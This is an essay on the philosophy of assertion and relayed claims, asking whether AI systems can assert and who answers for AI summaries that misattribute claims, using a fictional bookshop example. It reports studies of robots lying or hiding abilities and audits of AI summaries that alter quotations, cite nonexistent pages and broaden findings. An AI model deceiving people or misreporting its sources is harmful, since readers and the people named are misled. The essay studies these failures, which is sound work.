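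In *The Distinctive “Should” of Assertability*, Turri had 200 people rate how far they agreed that Maria should say she owns the watch, and whether the statement would be false, immoral, irrational, impolite or illegal. Ratings of falsehood best predicted whether people thought she should say it. Whether a curious neighbor or a federal prosecutor was asking made no significant difference. Turri concludes that people apply a standard specific to assertion and tied to truth. But people who took "should" to be about Maria's aim of giving the guest the right answer would also care mostly about whether the statement was false. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann asked participants what they had meant by "should not say", and most chose the reading about Maria's aims. When the story was rewritten to encourage the other reading, people mostly approved of the false but justified statement.

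The wording can't explain everything, though. Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, also used "should" and got the opposite result. His two studies had 1,091 participants in total. In the first, Bob has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. 80% of Americans, 75% of Germans and 83% of Japanese said Bob should say that she drives an American car. In the second, a woman at an airport asks Carlos where the Paris flight leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. If he had found the flight on the departures list, at least 96% in each country approved of his answer. If he only had a hunch, 12% of Americans, 7% of Germans and 2% of Japanese approved. Something in the stories must also affect the answers, and nobody seems to have identified what.

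Defenders of the knowledge rule can also say that Bob broke the rule but had a good excuse, like someone who promises to meet a friend at the airport but whose car breaks down on the way. On this view, people call his statement acceptable because they don't blame him for it. Kneer and Marsili, who are parties to this dispute, reply that almost nobody said the speaker broke a rule inadvertently when given that option. They also point out that people in several studies said the speaker *should* make the false claim, which is a strange thing to say about an excusable offence.

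So the evidence leans toward the rule that requires good reasons, at least for the few countries studied. Kneer and Marsili suggest that truth still determines whether an assertion succeeds. Reputation also seems to depend more on good reasons than on truth. They cite a 2023 study by Mélinda Pozzi and Diana Mazzarella in which people who made confident claims on good evidence kept their reputation when the claims proved false, while people whose confident claims were true but unsupported lost some credibility.

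Listeners may not be this fair in practice. Turri also asked people whether Maria's evidence justified her in saying that she had the watch. When the claim was true, 98% said that it did, but when it was false, only 40% did. With the options "actually does justify" and "only seems to justify", the figures were 83% and 10%. This doesn't always happen, since Kneer's participants mostly still called Bob's false belief justified. But if a colleague repeated a careful law firm's mistake, people might well judge her evidence much more harshly once the mistake came out.

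### Who says it, who wrote it, whose view it is

All these rules are for a speaker who expresses her own view in her own words. The sociologist Erving Goffman thought the word "speaker" combined several roles, and in *Forms of Talk* (1981) he separates three of them. The *animator* physically produces the words. The *author* chose the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and who "is committed to what the words say." In ordinary conversation, one person fills all three roles.

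A press secretary who reads out a statement that an aide drafted is only the animator. The aide is the author, and the government is the principal. If the statement is false, reporters will blame the government, and also the press secretary if she knew it was false. When she answers a question without a script, she is also the author, but listeners still take the answer as the government's.

An interpreter is also an animator, and the person she interprets for is the principal. They share authorship, because the speaker chose the sentiments and the interpreter chooses the words. Suppose a witness testifies in German that Harbour Listings cheated him, and the interpreter says "Harbour Books" in English. Nobody in court will think she is accusing Harbour Books herself, but the error is still hers, and she has to correct it. So a speaker can be responsible for an error in a claim without taking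 a position on whether the claim is true.

Someone who quotes another person rarely stays as neutral as an interpreter. *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies Goffman's scheme to a conversation in which Ann tells a story about something her husband, Don, said. Ann is the animator and Don the author, and in telling the story she holds him accountable for his words. But she also takes a stance on what he did by saying them. People can do this with a tone of voice or a raised eyebrow while reporting every word correctly.

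### From quotation to plain statement

Someone who relays a claim still makes a small assertion, about what its source said. *Retweeting* (Marsili, 2021) explains that "Jenny said: 'The restaurant opens at 5 pm'" is true if Jenny said it, whatever the restaurant's hours. The further a speaker moves from quotation, the more she adds to what the source said, and the more ways she can be wrong.

Say the law firm's page reads, "Harbour Listings has sent invoices for directory entries that customers say they never ordered. The company denies this." The colleague could pass it on in five forms:

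| Form | What the colleague says |
|---|---|
| Direct quotation | "The law firm writes, 'Harbour Listings has sent invoices for directory entries that customers say they never ordered.'" |
| Attributed paraphrase | "The law firm says Harbour Listings bills people for things they didn't order." |
| Summary of one source | "The law firm's page is a warning about Harbour Listings." |
| Synthesis of several sources | "Going by a law firm and a booksellers' forum, Harbour Books has a billing problem." |
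| Unattributed statement | "Harbour Books is known for billing fraud." |

When the colleague quotes directly, she adds little besides choosing the passage and where it starts and stops. Her own errors could be a wrong word, a wrong name or a misleading cut. Her cut here is questionable because she stopped before the company's denial.

When she paraphrases, she chooses the words. Here she changed "customers say they never ordered" to "they didn't order", which presents the customers' allegation as the firm's finding. The firm didn't claim this, so it can't be blamed for the difference. Writing "Harbour Books" for "Harbour Listings" would also have been her error.

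A summary adds a judgment about what matters, so its errors are mostly omissions and misplaced emphasis. It can mislead even when every word is defensible. For example, "a warning about Harbour Listings" is a fair description of the page, but it leaves out that the complaints concern only directory entries and that the company disputes them.

When the colleague synthesizes sources, she adds connections between them. Suppose the forum post is a complaint about an overcharge by "Harbour", meaning the bookshop, which had already refunded the customer. The colleague thinks the post and the law firm's page are about the same company, and treats them as two pieces of evidence for the same thing. Neither author said so. A conclusion that appears in none of her sources is her own claim, even if she names them all. Connecting sources this way is probably the easiest way for an honest person to end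 up accusing Harbour Books. Counting two articles as independent when one was copied from the other is another error of this kind.

A speaker who states a claim without attributing it vouches for its truth, so she becomes responsible for the source's errors as well as her own. Using the phrase "is known for" doesn't remove that responsibility. It sounds like a report of what people say, but it doesn't identify anyone a listener could ask.

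Speakers who say they heard a claim from someone else are blamed less if it is wrong, but they are also believed less. *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* (Mahr and Csibra, 2021) reports an experiment in which 427 people read short stories. In one, two brothers give different scores for a basketball game. A brother might say "I saw that", "Somebody told me that", or just give the score. Participants rated how much they believed each brother, then learned that both were wrong and rated how much they blamed each for misleading them. On six-point scales, "Somebody told me that" lowered belief by 1.7 points and blame by 1.5, compared with just giving the score.

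Adding "I saw that" made little difference compared with the plain statement, and a second experiment suggests why. When people misremembered the source of a plain statement, 86% of the time they recalled that the speaker had seen the event. A person who leaves out her source can therefore sound like a witness. But these statements reported specific events that the speakers could have seen. A general statement about a shop's reputation might not give the same impression, and citing a named law firm might well increase belief, whereas citing "somebody" reduces it.

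### What a relay doesn't excuse

People knowingly use this trade-off. Mahr and Csibra describe an experiment in which people passing on rumors tended to credit "a friend of a friend", a source close enough to be believable but too remote to question. A colleague who attributes a claim to "a website" does much the same. She avoids some of the blame for the claim, but her listeners can't check it.

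Someone who relays a claim is responsible for at least her choice of source, whatever the law on repeating a libel may require. If she chose an anonymous post by a rival from all the pages that mention a bookshop, quoting it accurately is a poor defence.

Someone who relays a claim usually implies that its source is worth listening to. In Marsili's example, friends are deciding when to go to a restaurant, and one of them says, "Jenny said that the trattoria opens at 5." He has asserted only that Jenny said it, but his friends will conclude that the restaurant probably does open at five, because otherwise he would have had no reason to mention it. If he knows that Jenny was almost certainly lying, they can accuse him of misleading them, but not of lying. He could have prevented this by adding "but I disagree". If he had said "As Jenny said", he would have endorsed the claim openly, and naming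 her would not have protected him.

Finally, the colleague is responsible for doubts she leaves out, both those in the source, such as the company's denial, and her own. If she thinks the law firm is trying to drum up clients, she should say so when she quotes it. Otherwise, her listeners will assume she knows of no reason to distrust the firm.

### The retweet

Reposting on social media is hard to place on this scale, because the person who does it supplies no words. Marsili argues against the view that a retweet means endorsement of the original post, while accepting that people often take it that way. Someone can retweet a claim and then say, without contradicting herself, that she only wanted to start a discussion, whereas "I agree, but I don't believe it" would be a contradiction. Many journalists state in their profiles that a retweet is not an endorsement, and readers seem to accept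 this. People also retweet things that nobody can agree with, such as pictures of kittens.

A retweet also differs slightly from a quotation, because people can misquote, while the platform reproduces the original post exactly and attaches the right name to it. Marsili compares retweeting to pointing at a billboard. A person who points suggests that the billboard is worth looking at, and her friends have to work out why. If the billboard appears to give information, the obvious reason is that she thinks the information is correct. So someone who retweets a claim she believes is false, hoping others will accept it, can be criticized in the same way as the friend who repeats Jenny's lie.

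Frigerio (2023), in *Sharing*, doubts that sharing has to be a communicative act, and likens the responsibilities of people who repost something to those of people who copy and distribute it. That seems right about someone who leaves photocopies of the law firm's page on every desk in the office. But her coworkers would still wonder why she did it, and most would probably assume she took the warning seriously. So in practice the two views may lead to similar judgments of her.

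A colleague who retweets the law firm's warning can't confuse Harbour Books with Harbour Listings, because retweeting doesn't let her change the name. If she adds "Don't buy from Harbour Books!", she makes that mistake in her own words. The greater danger of a plain retweet is that it is so easy to make and to disown. Repeating a rumor aloud at least requires remembering it and putting it into words, while a retweet takes a click or two. Marsili cites an estimate that retweets made up over a quarter of what people posted on Twitter in 2014. In *How online misinformation works* (2025), he counts reposting among the features of online communication that have changed speakers' incentives to be truthful.

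### Three questions

For most everyday cases, three questions are enough to sort out who is answerable for what:

1. Is the source named for this claim?
2. Does the source say it?
3. Would a reasonable listener take the speaker to vouch for it?

| Source named? | Source says it? | Speaker seems to vouch for it? | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Yes | The speaker, for the truth of the claim |
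| Yes | No | Either | The speaker, for misreporting the source, and for the claim too if she vouches for it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The source for the claim, the speaker for reporting it fairly |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Both, for the truth of the claim |

The words "for this claim" matter in the first question. A newspaper article may credit a law firm in its opening paragraph and then make ten statements, only four of which come from the firm. Readers can't tell which four, so they give the other six the firm's authority too. But the setting can identify a source without anyone naming it, as when an interpreter stands next to a witness.

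The answer to the second question is no for the colleague who cited a website over lunch, so the error is hers whether or not she seemed to believe the claim.

The third question is harder because the answer can change while the words stay the same. If the law firm really had accused Harbour Books, the colleague's remark "A law firm says they overbill" could be mere gossip while the table was swapping stories about local shops. If a customer had just asked her whether to place a large order there, the same remark would be advice, and he would reasonably assume she thought the firm might be right.

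## Whether an AI system can assert anything

When the colleague accuses Harbour Books over lunch, anyone at the table can ask her how she knows. A customer may take the same sentence just as seriously in the AI summary, but nobody at the search company wrote it or read it before it appeared. If the software asserted the claim, it should owe the customer an explanation of how it knows. Otherwise, perhaps the company asserted it, or perhaps nobody did.

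Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can assert anything, and more capable software may not settle the question. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the disputes over what language models can do to much older disagreements about the nature of language and thought.

### Something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current AI systems can't assert anything. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

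1. An entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world.
2. Assertion is a social practice with norms, so an asserter must also be open to sanction by those it deals with.
3. Current AI systems are not open to sanction.
4. Therefore, they can't assert.

A language model trained only to predict the next word fails the first test for assertion, because the function of its output is to be likely, not to describe anything. But developers usually train models further, often to give answers that are correct or supported by their sources. Butlin and Viebahn accept that this training may give the output a descriptive function. A system that summarises web pages would probably pass the first test.

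Being open to sanction is a harder condition for chatbots to meet. On Williams and Bayne's account in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and human ratings during training affect what chatbots later produce. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. It responds to criticism in a sense, but nobody would say that the button punishes it or that it had asserted a temperature. They think a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it.

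On this view, the AI system has not asserted that Harbour Books is known for billing fraud. The system loses nothing if customers stop reading its summaries, although the provider loses money.

One might object that people with nothing to lose can still make assertions. A man who falsely accuses a bookshop on his deathbed has still accused it. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is the kind of being whose reputation can matter to him. Toddlers are a harder case. Williams and Bayne point out that losing credibility is not bad for a young child in any robust sense. Yet a toddler who answers "zoo!" when her grandmother asks what she did today seems to be doing something very close to telling her.

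### Between toddling and walking

Williams and Bayne use the toddler to defend their own position. They start with three reasons to think that chatbots make assertions. First, chatbots are useful because their outputs are informative, which partly explains why companies keep building them. Second, chatbots seem to switch between stating, asking, quoting and pretending. A false sentence worries people in a chatbot's answer but not in a short story it has generated, which makes sense only if the answer presents something as fact. Third, much like people who have made a claim, chatbots give reasons when a user challenges them, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and withdraw statements that turn out to be unsupported.

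Williams and Bayne take four objections seriously, but argue that each shows only that chatbots have some ability to a limited degree:

| Objection: asserting requires... | Williams and Bayne's reply |
|---|---|
| understanding the words | Understanding can be partial. A blind person can partly grasp "red", and many systems now process images and sound as well as text. |
| beliefs and intentions | Some of a model's internal states work somewhat like beliefs or intentions. |
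| keeping track of what other people think | Children under three may be unable to do this in the way that classical theories demand, but they are already learning to tell people things. |
| being subject to the norms of assertion | Chatbots' behavior mostly fits these norms, which suggests at least a partial, implicit grasp of them. |

The reply about beliefs has some experimental support. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found patterns in the internal activity of two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This shows that the models internally distinguished true statements from false ones and that the distinction affected what they produced, but it doesn't prove that they believed anything.

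Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", whose output is to full assertion roughly what toddling is to walking. The self-cleaning thermometer doesn't qualify, because it can't explain its readings or switch from stating to asking.

The philosophers Green and Michel doubt that speech acts come in degrees, since someone has either placed a bet or not. Williams and Bayne reply that children acquire the abilities needed for assertion gradually, so it is implausible that they go from no assertion to full assertion at a single moment.

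That is a good reply about abilities, but it doesn't help much with responsibility. If a toddler points at a shopkeeper and shouts "thief!", nobody expects her to produce evidence, and her father apologises for her. If the AI system has proto-asserted that Harbour Books is known for billing fraud, the bookshop still needs to know who will answer for the claim, as the father did for his daughter's.

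### Nobody to stand behind the words

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) follow Brandom in treating assertion as an action that makes the speaker responsible for justifying the claim. Most writers on AI ethics agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. It follows that machines can't assert, so their outputs can't be testimony. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's "assertion" gives people no reason to believe anything unless one or more people accept responsibility for it.

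They also have their own explanation of why machines can't be responsible. Holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine that person feeling remorse, and we tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices. With something that looks like a filing cabinet, we wouldn't know what to look for. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but their main argument works with any account on which machines can't be responsible.

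Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion using Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. Chatbots adapt to what users type, but they don't reflect on norms and change their behavior accordingly, as the theory requires of participants in a discussion.

The last step of Sparrow and Flenady's argument is the weakest. Smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire, although nobody accepts responsibility for smoke. If a customer knew that 99 in 100 AI summaries were accurate, she would seem to have a good reason to believe the next one, even if nobody accepted responsibility for it. A defender could reply that she doesn't know this. She has seen smoke and fire together many times, but she has probably never tested a search engine's summaries, so she has to trust that someone else did. That makes responsibility important in practice, but it doesn't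 show that a machine's output could never be evidence by itself.

On Sparrow and Flenady's view, nobody has told the customer anything about Harbour Books unless the provider accepts responsibility for the summary. A provider that refuses is in an awkward position, because it offers people a text as information while declining to do what would make it worth believing.

People nevertheless treat chatbots as speakers, which they don't do with instruments such as thermometers. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that users argue with chatbots, treat a chatbot's corrections as corrections, cite chatbots as sources and get annoyed when they are evasive. Petruzella's main complaint is that people stop treating AI output as testimony when it concerns the system's own feelings, but the observation also applies to claims about bookshops. If treating something as a speaker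 carries obligations, users can't drop those obligations when they become inconvenient.

Petruzella concedes that these observations are not formal social science. They also show only how people treat the software, which doesn't establish what it can do. People sometimes treat a machine as if it were a person, as when they swear at a printer, without believing that it is one.

### The company as the speaker

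If the software can't take responsibility, perhaps its owner makes the assertion. A *proxy assertion* is one made on behalf of a person or organisation through a spokesperson or a device. The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that machine speech works similarly. He compared it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, where the request she makes is her father's. Nickel thought responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all."

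Butlin and Viebahn also recognise that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions. In the easiest cases, somebody clearly adopts the output. If the owner of Harbour Books has a chatbot draft a reply to a customer and sends it under her own name, she has asserted its contents. Green and Michel give a slightly harder case, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. No officer reads the notices, but the department implicitly endorses them all.

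On this view, the search company has accused Harbour Books of fraud through its software. That would give the bookshop somebody to complain to, but the comparison with the father has two problems.

He knew he wanted flour, but nobody at the search company wanted to say anything about Harbour Books, and probably nobody there had heard of it. Williams and Bayne therefore think that an ordinary conversation with a general-purpose chatbot has no clear candidate for the role Goffman called the principal.

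The other problem, which Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn, concerns the proxy. Someone who reads out a prepared statement is only a conduit, but a spokesperson who answers questions freely makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and her employer can reprimand her for getting them wrong. The AI system had no prepared statement to read, so it isn't a conduit. But if it works like the spokesperson, it needs the abilities that the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary.

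In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) adds a problem about the listener. Assertions create commitments between particular people, such as the colleague and the others at her table. When a chatbot produces what looks like an assertion, the user seems to become entitled to an explanation, but it is unclear who owes it to her. Löhr argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy can't resolve this "speech act responsibility gap", and that the chatbot itself seems to be the best candidate for responsibility. Either chatbots don't actually speak, and people are fundamentally mistaken about their output, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility to include them.

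A less dramatic solution may be for a company to promise publicly to stand behind every summary, explain on request where a claim came from, and correct it if it is wrong. The company would then have an obligation to every reader, including readers and bookshops it has never heard of. Newspapers accept a similar responsibility for articles the publisher hasn't read. The gap in responsibility therefore seems to depend partly on what companies have promised. If a company makes no such promise, the gap remains unless a court steps in.

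But the search company might be answerable for the sentence about Harbour Books without strictly having asserted it, just as an editor can take responsibility for readers' letters. That accountability would probably be enough for the bookshop.

### A useful fiction

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from a more basic doubt about whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything. Most theories of meaning require a speaker to have intentions, to have the right connections to the things named, or to follow conventions that the speaker could have broken. Chatbots seem to fail these requirements. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions.

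Yet people learn things from chatbots. Someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned the answer. Mallory explains this by proposing that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a speaker. Pretence can be a good way to learn about the real world. If a guide says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, people can work out roughly where the town is by pretending that Italy is a boot.

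Mallory applies this to a story about ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Its creator's secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He called such reactions "delusional thinking". Mallory thinks she may have known perfectly well what it was and been absorbed in it as people are in a play.

People can take part in a fiction without noticing it, so the customer who cancels her order may be doing so even though she doesn't seem to be pretending. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, give the example of a friend who tells someone to find Orion's belt and look up from there. The friend isn't thinking about a Greek hunter, but would admit, if challenged, that there isn't one in the sky. Whether a customer would make the same admission about an AI summary is an empirical question. Some would probably say they simply believed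 it.

Williams and Bayne have a different complaint, that Mallory treats chatbots as basically the same as calculators, only better props for the game. They think chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance, not only in appearance. Mallory allows that future systems might be real speakers, so the disagreement is partly about when a system is different enough from a calculator to be a real speaker.

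If Mallory is right, only a fictional character has accused Harbour Books, but the lost order is real. A theatre that leaves a loaded gun among its props can't excuse itself by saying that the play was fiction. Similarly, a company that supplies the props for this game could be responsible for the damage without having accused anyone.

### A category of its own

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, thinks that the usual theories exclude machines because they were made for humans. They assume that anyone who gives testimony intends to, can be judged as a rational and responsible agent, and can be trusted, as opposed to merely relied on. (A friend can betray someone, but a bridge can only collapse.) Freiman proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony", for output that meets three conditions:

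- It expresses a proposition, something that can be true or false.
- A machine generates and delivers it with no human directly involved.
- It strikes the audience as similar to what a human would produce.

The sentence about Harbour Books appears to meet all three conditions, so the customer has received AI-testimony. Freiman's concept lets philosophers study how people form beliefs from such sentences without attributing human-like agency to the software.

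The condition about resemblance is the most questionable. If the same system had entered "Yes" in a spreadsheet column headed "Billing fraud?", it would have seemed much less like a person talking. The entry might not count as AI-testimony, but Harbour Books could have lost just as many orders. Freiman could reply that the concept describes a new way of acquiring beliefs, and that deciding who is responsible for the harm is a separate task. Many of the theorists Freiman discusses already assign that responsibility to the people and organisations behind the technology. The concept is therefore more useful for explaining what happened to the customer than for deciding whom Harbour Books should blame.

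### Several meanings of "assert"

These philosophers mostly agree about what the software does but disagree about what counts as asserting. In the talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that machine output satisfies different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which is why language models seem to assert in one sense but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between the surface properties by which listeners recognise an assertion, such as grammatical form, and the deep properties that make it one.

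Applied to the AI summary, this approach might give these answers:

| If asserting means... | Has the AI system asserted that Harbour Books is known for billing fraud? |
|---|---|
| producing a sentence in the form of a statement | Yes |
| producing a sentence whose function is to inform | Probably |
| expressing what the speaker believes, or claims to believe | Disputed |
| risking a loss of credibility that would be bad for the speaker | Probably not |
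| owing a defence to anyone who asks | No, though it can generate one |

Whether an AI system can assert anything can reasonably depend on why someone is asking. Harbour Books might find that answer evasive, since it wants to know whether something has accused it. A psychologist studying why customers believe AI summaries mainly needs to know that the sentence looks like a statement. Someone deciding who must correct the record needs to find a party that can owe a correction. Neither the sentence's grammar nor evidence that the model has something like beliefs identifies that party.

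### Taking it back

The difference between generating a defence and being obliged to give one is clearest after an error. When the customer tells a chatbot that it has confused two companies, it will probably generate an apology and a corrected sentence. Williams and Bayne count such withdrawals as evidence that chatbots resemble asserters. Magnus and colleagues examined the apologies closely and found them much less convincing.

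Magnus and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology, which include accepting responsibility, being the right person to accept it, regretting the wrong, and committing to reform. They think chatbots do no better than the recorded voice that apologises to a bank's callers for the delay, which has almost none of these features. In one test, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost $130. Copilot produced several sympathetic sentences, including one about wanting to "help make things right", but it could do so only by offering another answer.

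Smith's list describes an ideal that many sincere human apologies fall short of, so Magnus and colleagues add an argument about agency. Accepting an apology assumes that the other party is accountable and can credibly commit to behaving differently. Chatbots tend to apologize whenever users complain, whether or not the complaint is justified. If a chatbot does better next time, that doesn't show that its apology expressed a decision to change.

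Mallory's make-believe doesn't help with apologies either. Pretending that a chatbot is telling us something can teach us facts about Burkina Faso, but pretending that it is sorry usually teaches us only more about the imaginary speaker. Magnus and colleagues allow that this could change. If a system apologized more strongly for worse errors, and not at all when it had been right, its apologies would at least contain useful information.

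Many people also apologise without meaning it, and a customer who has the correct answer may not care whether anyone is sorry. But Harbour Books needs more than a correction in one conversation. The colleague can correct herself to everyone who heard her, but a chatbot's correction reaches one user, and the next customer who searches for the bookshop may read the same accusation. Whether or not the software has asserted anything, the provider is the party that can take the claim back as widely as Harbour Books needs, by changing what the system shows to everyone, contacting users or publishing a correction.

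### What people without a theory think

Ordinary people are sometimes much more willing than philosophers to treat a machine as a speaker. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021), 333 Americans read about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot.

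When Ken's statement was false, 92% said he had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. In another version, the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true. In that case, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, but the difference was not significant. Participants also blamed the human and the robot about equally, whereas participants in the bank-hacking experiments blamed humans more than AI systems in the same role.

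Because a lie is normally an assertion, this suggests that people think a robot can assert things. But participants did not have to decide most of what philosophers argue about, because they were told what Ken thought and that the robot could make its own decisions. The story also involved deliberate deception, and people might less readily see an assertion when a system confuses two company names.

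People may not mean such answers literally, either. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) warns that survey participants may say a chatbot is conscious because they are pretending or because it seems the expected answer. Participants who say a robot lied may do so for the same reasons. Kneer cites some evidence against this from related research on knowledge. When participants could choose to say that a machine had "knowledge" in scare quotes, most preferred to say it had real knowledge.

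People also distinguish between kinds of robot deception. In a 2024 study of 498 people, described in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, participants rated a robot that hid one of its abilities as the most deceptive and approved of it least. According to Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024), 58% thought a robot's lie about something other than itself was justified. All three stories in the study were about robots, so the results don't show whether people would judge a human liar differently.

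The most relevant question for Harbour Books is whether people apply the same rules of assertion to chatbots as to each other. A European project led by Kneer is studying this. HERA's *NIHAI*, the project's page, lists several experiments that compare chatbots with human speakers, but the papers are still in preparation. The published work addresses related questions. In one experiment on difficult trade-offs, participants were more likely to want the fair option from an AI system than from a human when that option didn't produce the greatest overall benefit. In another, people were more likely to call a news item fake if it was false, but also if it misled them about its source, even when its content was true. This second result suggests that people care about where a claim really comes from as well as whether it is correct.

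A simple next step would be to repeat the airport story with a chatbot in place of Carlos. Nearly everyone approved when Carlos gave the wrong gate after reading it on the departures list. If people condemned a chatbot for the same answer on the same evidence, they would be holding it to a stricter rule.

### Not asserting is not relaying

Philosophers' doubts about whether an AI system can assert anything don't show that it only passes on what websites say, though a provider might use them to argue this in its defence. Similarly, a parrot that has lived in a law office may squawk "Harbour Books, fraud!" without accusing the bookshop or reporting the law firm's opinion.

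A relay also has to be faithful to its source, and someone has to be answerable for that. The law firm's page never mentioned Harbour Books, so the summary is unfaithful whether or not a machine can assert anything. Placing a link beside the sentence doesn't make it faithful.

The defence also undermines itself, because relaying a claim involves asserting that the source made it. If the system can't assert that Harbour Books is known for billing fraud, because it can't be sanctioned or held responsible, then for the same reason it can't assert that a law firm says so, and therefore can't relay the claim either, at least by itself.

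The provider could still relay a claim through its system, just as it could assert one. If it does neither, the summary is more like the reading on a kitchen scale, which nobody asserts, though a company that sells scales is still responsible for ones that regularly give the wrong weight. The sentence about Harbour Books is both false and unfaithful, so it would fail as the provider's assertion and as its relay. Whether it also means the product is defective depends on how often the system makes errors of this kind.

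## What happens to a claim when an AI system summarises its sources

One false sentence about Harbour Books doesn't show how reliable AI summaries are in general, but researchers have checked many thousands of sentences from such summaries against their sources. To produce a summary, an AI system usually finds sources, selects passages from them, generates new text and attaches links. At any of these steps, a claim can end up attributed to a source that doesn't make it.

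### From the web page to the summary

Suppose a search for Harbour Books returns the shop's website, a local newspaper article and the law firm's warning about Harbour Listings. The warning is about a different company, so the mix-up begins with the search results, before the system generates any text.

A page can also be on the right subject and still be a bad source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, gives many examples. When Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer relied on a satirical radio segment. When the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot about bird flu, the answer mentioned a vaccine trial "underway in Oxford" and cited an article from 2006. The claim may have matched the article, but it was almost twenty years out of date.

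Some sources are deliberately false. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested AI systems with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

These summaries can draw on different sources from the top search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and found that its AI Overviews cited only 44% of the pages in the top five ordinary results and relied more on commercial health publishers. Different sources aren't always worse, though. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied trending searches and found that the sites cited were on average more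 credible than the full first page of results, although slightly less credible than the top three.

After finding a page, the system selects passages from it and may never see the rest. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. One that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and one that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The Luna system worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or about a hundred words. On the law firm's page, Harbour Listings' denial comes after the accusation, so if the snippet stops before the denial, the system can't include it.

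The system then generates new sentences, and most changes to a claim happen at this step. It may name the wrong person, as when ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president with a remark by one of his ministers, although the page it cited had the right name. It may also drop a hedge, so that "items customers say they never ordered" becomes "items customers never ordered".

AI summaries can also change quotations. The EBU report describes an answer from the AI search engine Perplexity about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham. The BBC's article quoted a union leader objecting to "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" but kept the quotation marks. The new wording would be a fairly faithful paraphrase, but it is false as a quotation because readers take words in quotation marks to be exactly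 what she said.

Finally, the system attaches links, sometimes to pages that don't support the text beside them. In the health audit, an overview advised a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice. The linked page may not exist at all. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, mentions a ChatGPT answer that linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article about the European Union's enlargement goals for 2040, and the EU has no policy of that name.

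### Broader than the research

A broadened finding is harder to notice than an invented article, because it may sound like a fair summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a result to a whole category of people or things, stated it in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation.

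Some of these changes matter much more than others. In one trial, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", although the trial's conclusion didn't mention safety. Another summary reported that coffee "does not" significantly increase a kind of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract had "did not". The change to the present tense also counts as a broader claim, but it would mislead very few readers.

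Peters and Chin-Yee also tried asking the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. For most models, this made things worse. These are the numbers of generalised conclusions in summaries of 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained one:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
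| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

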